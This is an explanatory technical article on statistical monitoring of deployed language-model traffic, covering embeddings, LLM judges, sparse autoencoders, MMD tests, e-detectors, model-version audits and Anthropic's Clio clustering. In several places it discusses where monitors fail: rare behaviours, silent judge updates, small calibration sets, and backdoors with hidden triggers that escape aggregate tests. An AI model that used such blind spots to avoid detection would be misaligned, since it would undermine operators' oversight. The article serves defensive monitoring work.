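$$n = \frac{3\sqrt{2d}}{\delta^2} \approx 13{,}400$$

The broad test therefore needs about 15 times as many conversations. But an operator who watches only one of the other 999 coordinates will never detect the change.

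If all 1,000 coordinates are tested separately, each limit has to be about 4.7 standard errors to keep the overall chance of a false alarm the same as for one three-sigma test. The shift reaches that limit after 2,200 conversations, but only because the whole change is in one coordinate. If a shift of the same total length were spread evenly over all 1,000, the separate tests would need about 2.2 million conversations, while the test of the whole vector would still need 13,400. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports a similar loss of sensitivity in simulations of 30-day monitoring periods with stricter limits for many features.

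How quickly an operator can detect a change depends on whether the change is concentrated in a few of the numbers that represent the text.

### Five ways to turn text into numbers

| Representation | Best at detecting | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | New habits of wording | Changes of meaning that use the same words |
| Classifier or judge scores | The fault that the question describes | Other faults |
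| Embeddings | Broad changes of topic | Tone, style and small but important details |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Specific properties, including some that nobody expected | Properties the autoencoder did not learn |
| Yes/no concepts | Changes in a few properties that people can name | Properties missing from the list |

To monitor word frequencies, a program computes the share of conversations that contain each word and compares it with the baseline. This takes little more computation than counting log entries, and it could have picked out "goblin" before anyone at OpenAI suggested the word. However, with three-sigma limits, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would produce about 135 false alarms per comparison. Word frequencies also capture little of the text's meaning. If a model stops warning that a medicine is not safe with alcohol and starts calling it safe, the main difference is one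 "not", which is lost among millions of others.

A classifier or judge gives each conversation a score for one property. Judges are expensive, but they can take the purpose of a text into account. *MOSS* (Nesen, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the US retailer Target in which a language model rates product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. A second prompt sorts the low scores by likely cause. In more than six months, the monitor found two confirmed defects. One filled empty places in a recommendation list from an unsuitable source, so a children's board book appeared with an adult horror paperback.

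Nesen and colleagues also compared judges with embeddings on 421 recommendations that people had labelled. When the products had to be substitutes for each other, the judge o3 caught 74% of the bad recommendations and wrongly flagged 7% of the good ones, while Target's own embeddings caught 47% and wrongly flagged 12%. When the products only had to be related, both methods caught 82%, and the embeddings raised fewer false alarms. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data, but they suggest that a judge helps most when a good answer requires more than similarity.

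Embeddings don't require a question and take much less computation. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses a small model that turns a text into 384 numbers in 8 milliseconds. At that speed, one graphics processor could embed 10 million texts in about 22 hours. The numbers mostly reflect what a text is about, so they can miss how it is written. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) searched for outputs in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, and ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops instead of one that repeated itself.

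It can also be hard to target a known concern with an embedding monitor. Zhou and colleagues created a stream of restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. A monitor that measured similarity to a text about ambience was slow to detect the change. A monitor that used the actual difference between the average embeddings before and after the change detected it quickly, but an operator doesn't know that difference in advance.

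Jiang and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a list of numbers. The autoencoder is a network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to something a person can name, such as a mention of dogs. Another language model names the feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. A program records which features are active in each document, and the operator compares how often each feature appears in different periods.

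With this method, Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. One change they found was that models from GPT-4.1 onward offered personalised follow-ups. Comparing datasets with a language model alone cost two to eight times as much as using sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders still cost more than ordinary embeddings, because in this study a model with 70 billion parameters had to read every text.

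The features also depend on what the autoencoder learned and on who prepared it. Jiang and colleagues had labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features. They suggest that some were missing because the supplier, Goodfire, had removed many harmful ones, which an operator looking for misuse would need most. Labels can also be wrong, and a general feature sometimes stays inactive when a more specific one activates instead.

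With yes/no concepts, a language model answers a list of narrow questions about each text, such as "Does the review mention the ambience of the restaurant?" The operator can plot the share of yes answers to each question on a control chart. With the right question, the rise from 52% to 88% would reach three standard errors after fewer than 20 reviews. Longer lists take more compute. If the model answers each question separately, 20 questions about 10,000 conversations require 200,000 calls. People can write the list in advance, or a detector can generate new questions as data arrive.

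### Centroid distance and maximum mean discrepancy

An embedding test needs a way to reduce two clouds of points to one number. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* uses the centroid, which is the average of the baseline embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_N$. The distance of a new response with embedding $e$ is

$$d(e) = 1 - \cos(e, c), \qquad c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

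where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The program flags a response if its distance is too many standard deviations above the baseline average.

An operator could average these distances over a day's traffic, but the average would not show some changes. Suppose half the baseline conversations are about cooking and half are about travel, and the two groups lie equally far from the centroid on opposite sides. If travel grows to 90% of traffic, the average distance stays the same. Comparing the new traffic's centroid with the baseline centroid would detect this change, but it would miss a change in spread. If all answers used to be moderately formal, and half are now very formal and half very casual, the average is still moderately formal.

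Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect both changes. It uses a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. For $m$ embeddings $x_i$ from the baseline and $n$ embeddings $y_j$ from new traffic, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

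The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the result is zero on average.

If all the old answers in the formality example score 0 and the new ones are split equally between −1 and 1, the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ gives an average similarity of 1 among the old answers, 0.57 among the new ones and 0.61 between the groups. The squared MMD is therefore $1 + 0.57 - 2 \times 0.61 = 0.35$, even though both groups have an average formality of 0.

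This kernel shape is called Gaussian, and with it the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The kernel's width determines which differences are easy to detect, and a common choice is the median distance between baseline embeddings. The calculation compares every pair of embeddings. Two groups of 1,500 have 4.5 million pairs, but a single day of the invented service has about 50 trillion, so the operator has to use samples.

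### How well embedding tests work on language-model traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used MMD to look for people who send a model many queries to train a copy of it. They mixed queries from four published attack methods with normal queries from public datasets, in windows of 1,500 queries. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results from comparing samples of normal queries with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks to set it.

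The table compares MMD with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the baseline average relative to the baseline's normal spread. The first row shows false alarms, and the other rows show the share of windows detected.

| Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
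| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

If the operator of the invented service divided all its traffic into windows of this size, it would have about 6,700 windows a day. MMD would then give about 20 false alarms a day, and Mahalanobis distance would give almost 950.

Detection depends on the window size and the embedding model. On five of the pairings of attack and normal queries, MMD detected a 5% share of attack queries in 74% of windows of 1,500 queries but in only 1% of windows of 100. Across five embedding models, the detection rate for a 5% share ranged from 52% to 72%.

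This method needs too much traffic to detect rare behaviours. The squared MMD grows with the square of the unusual share, while its random variation shrinks only in proportion to the size of the window. If the unwanted behaviour in the invented service doubles, the added share is 0.01%, which is 500 times smaller than 5%. Detecting it would take a window roughly 250,000 times as large, or 375 million conversations, which is more than five weeks of traffic. A reliable judge that reads 100,000 conversations a day can detect the same doubling in about two days.

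MMD also depends on a clean baseline. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of the baseline with attack queries, the detection rate for windows containing 5% attack queries fell from 60% to 31%. When they replaced 5%, the test detected almost none of these windows, because they now resembled the baseline. It also flagged 63% of the normal windows.

The false-alarm rate of 0.3% comes from normal queries in the same dataset as the baseline, so it doesn't account for ordinary changes in real traffic. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured such changes in WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It used MAUVE, an embedding-based score from 0 to 1 that is higher for more similar texts. Random samples of 1,000 prompts scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from earlier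 and later periods scored 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places, such as California and Tokyo, only 0.05.

Embeddings register real shifts easily. BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, separated different groups of users from random samples less clearly, falling only from 0.57 for random samples to 0.49 for different groups. But an embedding test would probably raise alarms all the time if its baseline were several months old or if it ignored changes in where users live.

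### Conversations that depend on one another

The calculations so far treat conversations as independent, as does the false-alarm guarantee of Zhou and colleagues. In real traffic, messages in the same conversation share a topic, and a user's conversations often resemble each other. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users in WildChat often reused the same template, and variations of one template appeared several times in their small manual sample.

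A sample of dependent messages is less informative than an independent sample of the same size. If each conversation contributes 10 messages and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of an average is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times as large as for independent messages. An average over 100,000 messages is then only as precise as one over about 18,000 independent messages.

Sampling one message per account removes most of the dependence between messages but hides much of what heavy users do, because a script with 50,000 requests counts as much as a person with one. The operator can instead keep all the messages and set the threshold by comparing whole normal days with each other, so that the normal results include the dependence. But four weeks provide only 378 pairs of days, and many pairs share a day, so they are little help in estimating rare extremes. This method also requires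 a period of normal behaviour. In the dialogues of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the baseline itself deteriorated, and most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target for one of the quality measures.

### Changes in the measuring model

A counter works the same way every day, but a judge or embedding model can change. Providers sometimes update models without notice, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that monitoring error rates will not reveal such updates. A changed judge returns different scores, but they are still valid, so they don't register as errors.

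Small changes to a judge can have large effects. Nesen and colleagues revised the instructions for o3 to make its output easier for software to read and to reduce the number of alerts. In their tests, the share of recommendations it flagged fell from 24% to 20%, and the share of bad substitutes it caught fell from 63% to 32%. An operator who made this change without measuring a new baseline might mistake the drop in flags for better recommendations. With the same instructions, GPT-5's score for separating good recommendations from bad ones fell from 0.84 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives.

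Operators can prevent silent updates by running a fixed version of an open-weight model on their own servers, but they may eventually want a better model. More commonly, operators have the judge score the same stored conversations at regular intervals. Any consistent change in those scores must come from the judge, because the conversations are the same.

A fixed set of conversations only reveals changes that affect the kinds of conversation it contains, so it becomes less useful as traffic changes. It may also be too small for rare behaviours. The rise in the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.109%, which looks like a doubling of the unwanted behaviour, would add only about one false flag among 10,000 harmless stored conversations.

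Nesen and colleagues recommend combining a fixed set with a record of past scores. Their program compares each run with the previous seven days, and the latest seven days with the latest 30. It issues a warning if the share of flagged recommendations rises by 15 percentage points in the first comparison or 10 in the second, and it applies similar limits to the average score. These limits are initial guesses, and the four-point fall after the revision would not have triggered a warning based on the flagged share. The record also doesn't show whether a change in scores came from the judge or the product.

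Updating an embedding model causes a more obvious break, because coordinates from different versions usually cannot be compared. The operator needs stored texts from the baseline period to recompute the baseline, as after a change of judge.

### Clear shifts that do not matter

With enough data, even tiny changes become statistically clear. Over 10 million independent conversations, a shift of 0.001 standard deviations in one coordinate exceeds three standard errors, though it is a hundredth the size of the shift in the dimension example. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, point out that every anomaly detector needs a specification of what counts as a change. The open problems they list include separating relevant shifts from irrelevant ones and explaining shifts in embeddings that people can't interpret.

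Operators can easily filter out some irrelevant changes in text, but only once they have recognised them. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for agents that raised false alerts when the agents' input contained automatic notices, because technical words such as "timeout" resembled the detector's examples of bad behaviour. Skipping the notices reduced false alerts by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions.

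The operator can also require a minimum distance before raising an alarm, but distance is a poor guide to harm. Seegmiller and Preum compared small models trained on prompts from one period or user group with models trained on data that matched the test prompts. Across time, the mismatched models did worse in 44% of the comparisons and better in 37%. Across user groups, they did worse in 87% and better in 2%, although the shift measured by MAUVE was slightly smaller. Part of this gap may come from the study's design, because the models compared across time shared much of their training data. Among the comparisons across time, though, larger shifts tended to come with worse results.

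The routine expert labels that Ginart and colleagues recommend avoid this problem because they measure accuracy directly. They work for faults that experts can recognise in a single answer and that are common enough to appear in a small sample. The Lisbon hotel case meets neither condition, because each answer is correct and the update affects only about 11,000 of 10 million conversations a day. With so few conversations affected, a minimum distance high enough to ignore a football tournament would almost certainly hide the update too.

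## Detectors that learn what has changed

An operator who doesn't know what will change could have a program search recent conversations for whatever differs most from the baseline, and then test that difference. But an ordinary test assumes that the difference was chosen before looking at the data. With the 1,000 coordinates of the earlier example, there is a 93% chance on a normal day that at least one lies more than three standard errors from its usual average, so a program that picks the most extreme coordinate and tests it against that limit will nearly always raise a false alarm. Stricter limits can correct for 1,000 candidates, but a program that can invent any yes/no question about a text has no fixed number of candidates to correct for.

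Repeated checking adds false alarms, as with the weekly confidence intervals described earlier. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the same problem with ordinary p-values.

A program can avoid both problems by choosing its measure from past conversations and testing it only on the next one. It can then repeat this for each new conversation. The remaining difficulty is how to add up evidence from a measure that keeps changing.

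### Testing by betting

Statisticians treat the procedure as a betting game. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each observation, it predicts how the new data will differ from the baseline and bets part of its money on that prediction. The game is designed so that if nothing has changed, the program's expected winnings are never positive, however it bets. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change.

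Suppose half of all restaurant reviews normally mention ambience, and the bettor predicts that this share has risen. Its return $r$ is 1 minus the normal share (+0.5) if the next review mentions ambience, and 0 minus the normal share (−0.5) if it doesn't. With a stake of $\lambda = 0.5$, the bettor multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda r$, which is 1.25 or 0.75. These average to 1 if half of reviews still mention ambience, so the bet is fair. If the share rises to 90%, the bettor's wealth typically grows by about 19% per review and reaches 20 after about 17 reviews.

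The wealth is an e-value, which *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) defines as a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, by Markov's inequality, the probability that the wealth is at least $1/\alpha$ at any one check is at most $\alpha$. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the same limit for the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$. If nothing has changed, the wealth therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the operator checks after every review for years.

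CUSUM fits this description too. In the invented service, each day's count $x_t$ added $x_t \ln 1.3 - 3$ to the sum. This is the logarithm of the factor $1.3^{x_t}e^{-3}$, and that factor averages exactly 1 on normal days. The chart is equivalent to a bettor who always predicts a 30% rise, and the threshold of $\ln 365$ corresponds to a wealth of 365.

### E-detectors

A single bettor is a poor monitor because it loses money while it waits for a change. In the ambience example, its wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per normal review. After 1,000 normal reviews it has almost nothing left, and it would then need about 205 reviews at the new rate, instead of 17, to bring its wealth to 20.

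*E-detectors*, the 2022 paper that introduced the method, solves this by starting a new bettor with one unit of money at every observation. A bettor that starts just after the change has lost nothing. If all of them make the same bets from then on, the program doesn't need to track them separately. Their total wealth is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

The 1 is the new bettor's money. Here are five reviews from the ambience example:

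| Review | Mentions ambience? | $1 + M_{t-1}$ | Multiplied by | $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.81 |
| 3 | No | 3.81 | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| 4 | Yes | 3.86 | 1.25 | 4.82 |
| 5 | Yes | 5.82 | 1.25 | 7.28 |

Five bettors have brought in five units, so the total would average 5 if nothing had changed. If every later review also mentioned ambience, the total would pass 100 at the fifteenth.

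An e-detector is any non-negative running total $M$ that satisfies the following condition when nothing has changed, for every rule $\tau$ that decides when to stop from the data so far:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

In the game, this means that the bettors' expected total wealth never exceeds the expected amount they brought in. If the operator raises an alarm when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$, then $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$ at the alarm, so the expected time to a false alarm must also be at least $1/\alpha$. An operator who wants an average run length of at least 10,000 observations can set the threshold at 10,000.

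Taking the richest bettor's wealth gives CUSUM, and adding up all the bettors' wealth gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a related method from the 1960s.

### A calibration set in place of the baseline

To keep the game fair, the operator has to know the normal average of whatever the bettor chooses to measure. In the example this was one half, but nobody knows it in advance for a question that a program has just invented. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set, a sample of normal observations that the operator sets aside before monitoring begins. At each step, the bettor supplies a witness function $\hat{f}_t$, which should give high values to observations from after the change and low values to those from before. The return on the new observation $X_t$ is

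$$r_t = \hat{f}_t(X_t) - \bar{f}_t$$

where $\bar{f}_t$ is the average value of the witness function over the calibration set.

The bettor must choose the witness function without using the calibration set. Otherwise, it could choose a function that happens to have low values on those particular observations. The calibration average would then be too low, and the bettor would make money on normal traffic.

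Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$ in the limit as the calibration set grows. Apart from the bettor's ignorance of the calibration set, the proof assumes that:

- observations are independent of one another and of the calibration set, which is a random sample of normal data;
- the witness functions have bounded values, and the stakes are small enough that no bettor goes bankrupt;
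- the possible witness functions are simple enough for the calibration average to approach the true average for all of them at once;
- extremely long waits don't dominate the average time to a false alarm (if that average is unlimited, the guarantee holds anyway).

The theorem doesn't specify how large the calibration set must be.

### How the bettors choose

Before each bet, the program estimates when the change happened, labels earlier observations as "before" or "after", and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This classifier is the next witness function. If nothing has changed, the program still splits the observations, but the classifier is fitted only to noise, so betting with it on the next observation earns nothing on average. Zhou and colleagues tested four bettors, all with a fixed stake of 0.5.

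The embedding bettor works on ordinary embeddings. For every possible moment of change, it computes the distance between the average embeddings before and after, weighted to favour splits with many observations on both sides. It keeps the best split and trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. A second bettor does much the same with a small sparse autoencoder of 32 features.

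The concept bettor turns the text into answers to yes/no questions. GPT-4.1 mini lists key phrases for each observation, and a clustering program groups the phrases into 25 topics. A statistical test then finds the topics whose frequency changed most, and the language model turns these into questions and answers them for every past observation. The bettor keeps at most four questions, choosing those whose answers differ most before and after the estimated change. Staff can word the instructions for listing key phrases to focus on what interests them, such as the quality of clinical notes rather than their writing style.

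The ensemble averages the totals $M_t$ of the embedding and concept bettors, which is valid because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. If one bettor fails completely, the ensemble can still detect the change, but the other bettor's total has to reach twice the threshold. This takes only four more reviews at the growth rate in the ambience example.

### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

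In the first experiment, each stream contained 50 normal restaurant reviews followed by 300 in which the share mentioning ambience was 88%, up from 52%. The second used photographs of seabirds, and the share showing a yellow bill or a white crown increased after the first 50 images. The third used real clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco, where a vendor had updated an AI scribe (software that drafts notes for doctors) on 25 February 2026. Each observation recorded the edits a rheumatologist had made to a draft before signing it. The streams had 100 observations from the 60 days before the update and 150 from the 60 days after.

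All bettors used 30 calibration observations. They placed no bets during a burn-in period of 30 observations for reviews and birds and 75 for notes. The delay was the average number of observations from the change to the alarm, or to the end of the stream if no alarm came.

| Stream | Change | Fastest | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ambience, 52% to 88% | Concept bettor | Ensemble second |
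| Birds | Yellow bill, 17% to 64% | Ensemble | Concept bettor second |
| Birds | White crown, 30% to 95% | Ensemble | Concept bettor second, all four close |
| Clinical notes | Model update | Ensemble and embedding bettor | Autoencoder and concept bettors slower |

The concept bettor did best on reviews because the change concerned one property that a question could name. It selected questions about ambience or atmosphere and was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true difference between the average embeddings. For the yellow bills, it used questions about yellow beaks. For the white crowns, it sometimes used questions about dark heads, the opposite property, which reflect the same change.

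The scribe update made drafts shorter and changed their structure, so many aspects of the edits changed at once. Embeddings are well suited to detecting this kind of change. The concept bettor was slower, but the hospital's AI staff found it more useful because they could read its questions. In 18 streams it ended with 72 questions, 46 of them about unneeded content in the drafts. On average, the answer to those 46 was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after, which agrees with doctors' reports that they had less to delete.

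The questions about clinical accuracy are harder to interpret. In one stream, the share of drafts with missing or incorrect medication, treatment or procedure details fell from 59% to 43%. In another, the share of edits that corrected inaccurate details such as medication orders or treatments rose from 54% to 74%. These questions aren't identical, but an operator who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the update made the drafts more accurate. Zhou and colleagues warn that a question may track something that only occurs alongside the real cause, and they think experts need to interpret the results.

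The learning bettors beat the fixed monitors in most comparisons, although on yellow bills one fixed monitor kept up with the embedding and autoencoder bettors. The fixed monitors used conformal test martingales, which bet on how each new score ranks among the earlier ones. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a known weakness of this method. Observations from after the change enter the comparison group, so later ones soon look normal. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, only a small fraction of such tests detected a change that had cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Some of the learning bettors' advantage may therefore come from their fixed calibration set. The calibration set can't explain all of the results, because the monitor that knew the true difference also used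 conformal test martingales and was still the fastest on reviews.

To limit cost, Zhou and colleagues tested the concept bettor and the ensemble on only 30 streams, compared with 100 for the rest, so small differences in rank mean little. Cost also led them to run only the cheaper bettors on streams without a change. They infer that the concept bettor's false alarms are also under control because it uses the same game. The clinical streams overlapped heavily, with each drawing 150 of the same 190 notes from after the update, so they are repeated tests of a single event.

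### Whether 30 calibration observations are enough

Zhou and colleagues chose 30 calibration observations based on simulations with no change. They tried calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000, with 2,000 streams for each setting. The average run length fell below its target only with 10 calibration observations and a target of 10,000.

Each simulated stream had its own calibration set, but an operator has only one, and it may be unrepresentative. If half of normal reviews mention ambience, there is an 18% chance that 12 or fewer of 30 calibration reviews do. With 12, the estimated share is 40%. A bettor that keeps predicting more ambience then multiplies its wealth by 1.3 after a review that mentions ambience and by 0.8 after one that doesn't, instead of by 1.25 and 0.75. Its wealth grows by about 2% per review although nothing has changed, and on average passes 10,000 in fewer than 500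 reviews. Averaging over many calibration sets hides such cases, because an error in the other direction makes false alarms extremely rare. A bettor that keeps changing its prediction would gain less from the error.

Two recent methods protect the operator against a bad calibration set, but both require a fixed score for each observation, so they don't learn what to measure. In the first, by Shaer and colleagues, each bet pays a tax that covers the possible error in the calibration set. Liu, Prinster and Orabona give the tax as

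$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ calibration observations and a probability $\delta$ that the error is larger. With $n = 30$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the tax is 0.25. The bettor then profits only if new scores rank, on average, above three quarters of the calibration scores, instead of above half. Lowering the tax to 0.05 takes about 740 calibration observations.

The taxed method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is stricter than limiting the average run length. Its bets also lose money before a change, and its typical detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. Liu, Prinster and Orabona reduce this loss by dividing the initial money among bettors with different starting times. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their version detected changes two to five times as fast as earlier methods. They prove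 that under the stricter guarantee, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of normal observations before the change.

The other method replaces the tax with exact odds. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, start from the fact that 30 calibration scores divide the number line into 31 gaps. The first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If the calibration scores happen to leave one gap unusually wide, more new scores will fall into it, so a gap that has already received a score becomes more likely to receive the next one. The probability that score number $t$ falls into gap $j$ is

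$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. Bets at these odds are exactly fair, even with 30 calibration observations. However, the odds also adapt to a real change. If the scores are different from the start, the bettor's average return at observation 280 is only about a tenth of what it was at first. Kuang and Xia prove that any method with this kind of guarantee has limited power when the calibration set is small.

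### Dependent conversations and large services

Dependence between observations is more dangerous for a detector that learns than for a fixed one, because the bettor can learn to exploit it. Suppose half of all messages mention price, but messages in the same conversation arrive together, so each matches the previous one 75% of the time. A bettor that always predicts a repeat multiplies its wealth by 1.25 three times out of four and by 0.75 otherwise. Its wealth grows by about 10% per message even though nothing has changed.

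The guarantee in *E-detectors* doesn't require independence, as long as each bet is fair given everything that came before. Zhou and colleagues' method can't meet this condition, because its calibration average stays the same whatever the previous message contained. Sampling one message per account would again remove most of the dependence, but with the same drawback.

An unannounced update to the language model that answers the bettor's questions can also cause a false alarm, as it can with any judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge.

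The experiments all used far less data than a large service produces. Their streams had at most 350 observations, and the targets for the average run length were in the hundreds. If the operator of the invented service applied a target of 300 to the 100,000 conversations a judge reads each day, the operator could get a false alarm every four minutes. Limiting false alarms to one a month requires a threshold of 3 million, which is 300 times the highest target in the simulations.

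A calibration set of 30 conversations would also be useless for the unwanted behaviour in the invented service, which occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000. The set would almost certainly contain no cases, so the estimated normal rate would be zero. A bettor that predicted more cases would never lose money, and every case would multiply its total by 1.5. The total would pass 3 million after about 12 cases, so the first false alarm would come after little more than a day instead of a month. As with uniform sampling, estimating the rate to within about 10% would require about a million conversations.

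The concept bettor is also expensive. Running the language model cost a median of $2.26 for a stream of reviews and $13.59 for a stream of clinical notes, and a stream took a median of 27 minutes. At the price per clinical note, monitoring 100,000 conversations would cost about $5,400 a day if that many arrived daily. The actual cost could be higher, because the model has to answer each new question for all the earlier observations.

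### Comparing two models on the same prompts

An operator that still has the old version of a model can do without a calibration set. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to both versions and score each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ. For each prompt, with $b$ for the old version's score and $b'$ for the new one's, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

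$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

If the two versions behave alike, $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ averages zero whatever the network has learned, so nobody has to estimate a normal average.

The number $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for small changes. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the versions as the largest average difference that any permitted network could detect. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the multiplier averages at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which is never more than 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. Basic e-detectors have no such tolerance and will eventually respond to harmless changes too.

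Richter and colleagues first tested for any change at all, with $\epsilon = 0$. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on unsafe answers and saved 10 versions of each during training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

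They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, all of which made it more toxic. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse less. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance that a change of sampling settings alone produces, the test detected all five versions every time. It detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's actual distance from the original. In a separate test of translation quality, about 100 prompts were enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator in nearly every run.

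Choosing the tolerance is difficult because the distance is hard to estimate. For two of the toxic versions, the estimate kept rising until Richter and colleagues had used their entire set of prompts. Even a small tolerance can hide a rare fault. If the unwanted behaviour in the invented service doubles, the average score changes by at most 0.0001, well below the tolerance of 0.0038. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger.

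The test also requires a score for the behaviour in question, so its network learns how the scores differ but does not identify new behaviours to score. The test compares only the models, using prompts that the operator supplies. If many students join the service at the start of term, both versions will respond to them in the same way, and the test will not detect the change.

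## Finding new kinds of use by clustering conversations

An operator can also search for new activity without choosing a score or a question. A program groups similar conversations and writes a short description of each group, so staff can read a few thousand descriptions instead of millions of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to do this.

### How Clio groups conversations

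Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, which staff can narrow with a yes/no question, such as whether a conversation relates to US politics. It then works in six steps:

1. Extracting facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Clio computes simple ones, such as the number of turns, directly. For others, a small language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences.
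2. Embedding. Another model turns each answer into 768 numbers.
3. Clustering. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
4. Naming. A larger model reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it. It writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description that should fit only the cluster.
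5. Building a hierarchy. The model proposes broader categories for neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to a category. Repeating this reduces thousands of clusters to a few dozen at the top level.
6. Removing private detail. The instructions in steps 1 and 4 tell the models to leave out anything that could identify someone. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a further model rates each description for privacy so that Clio can delete the revealing ones.

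For example, one person in a public dataset asked for a caption for a video about small businesses. Clio placed the request in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", within a top-level category about digital marketing.

The choice of facet determines what the clusters can reveal. In the Lisbon example, the users' requests are the same before and after the update, so clusters of requests would not change. A facet that describes the assistant's recommendation would not help either. The instructions in step 1 forbid proper nouns, so the summary would omit the hotel's name.

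### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and at least 92% in every language. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the model's tendency to avoid writing about such subjects, which made the test data worse.

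People also checked the separate steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations that covered several topics. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

These tests are good evidence that Clio can sort conversations into common topics. They are weaker evidence that it can find new ones, because Clio received the list of 20 topics and each had nearly 1,000 conversations on average. When Clio created the top-level categories itself, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category that also covered fixing technology problems. A small new activity could go unnoticed in a mixed category like that.

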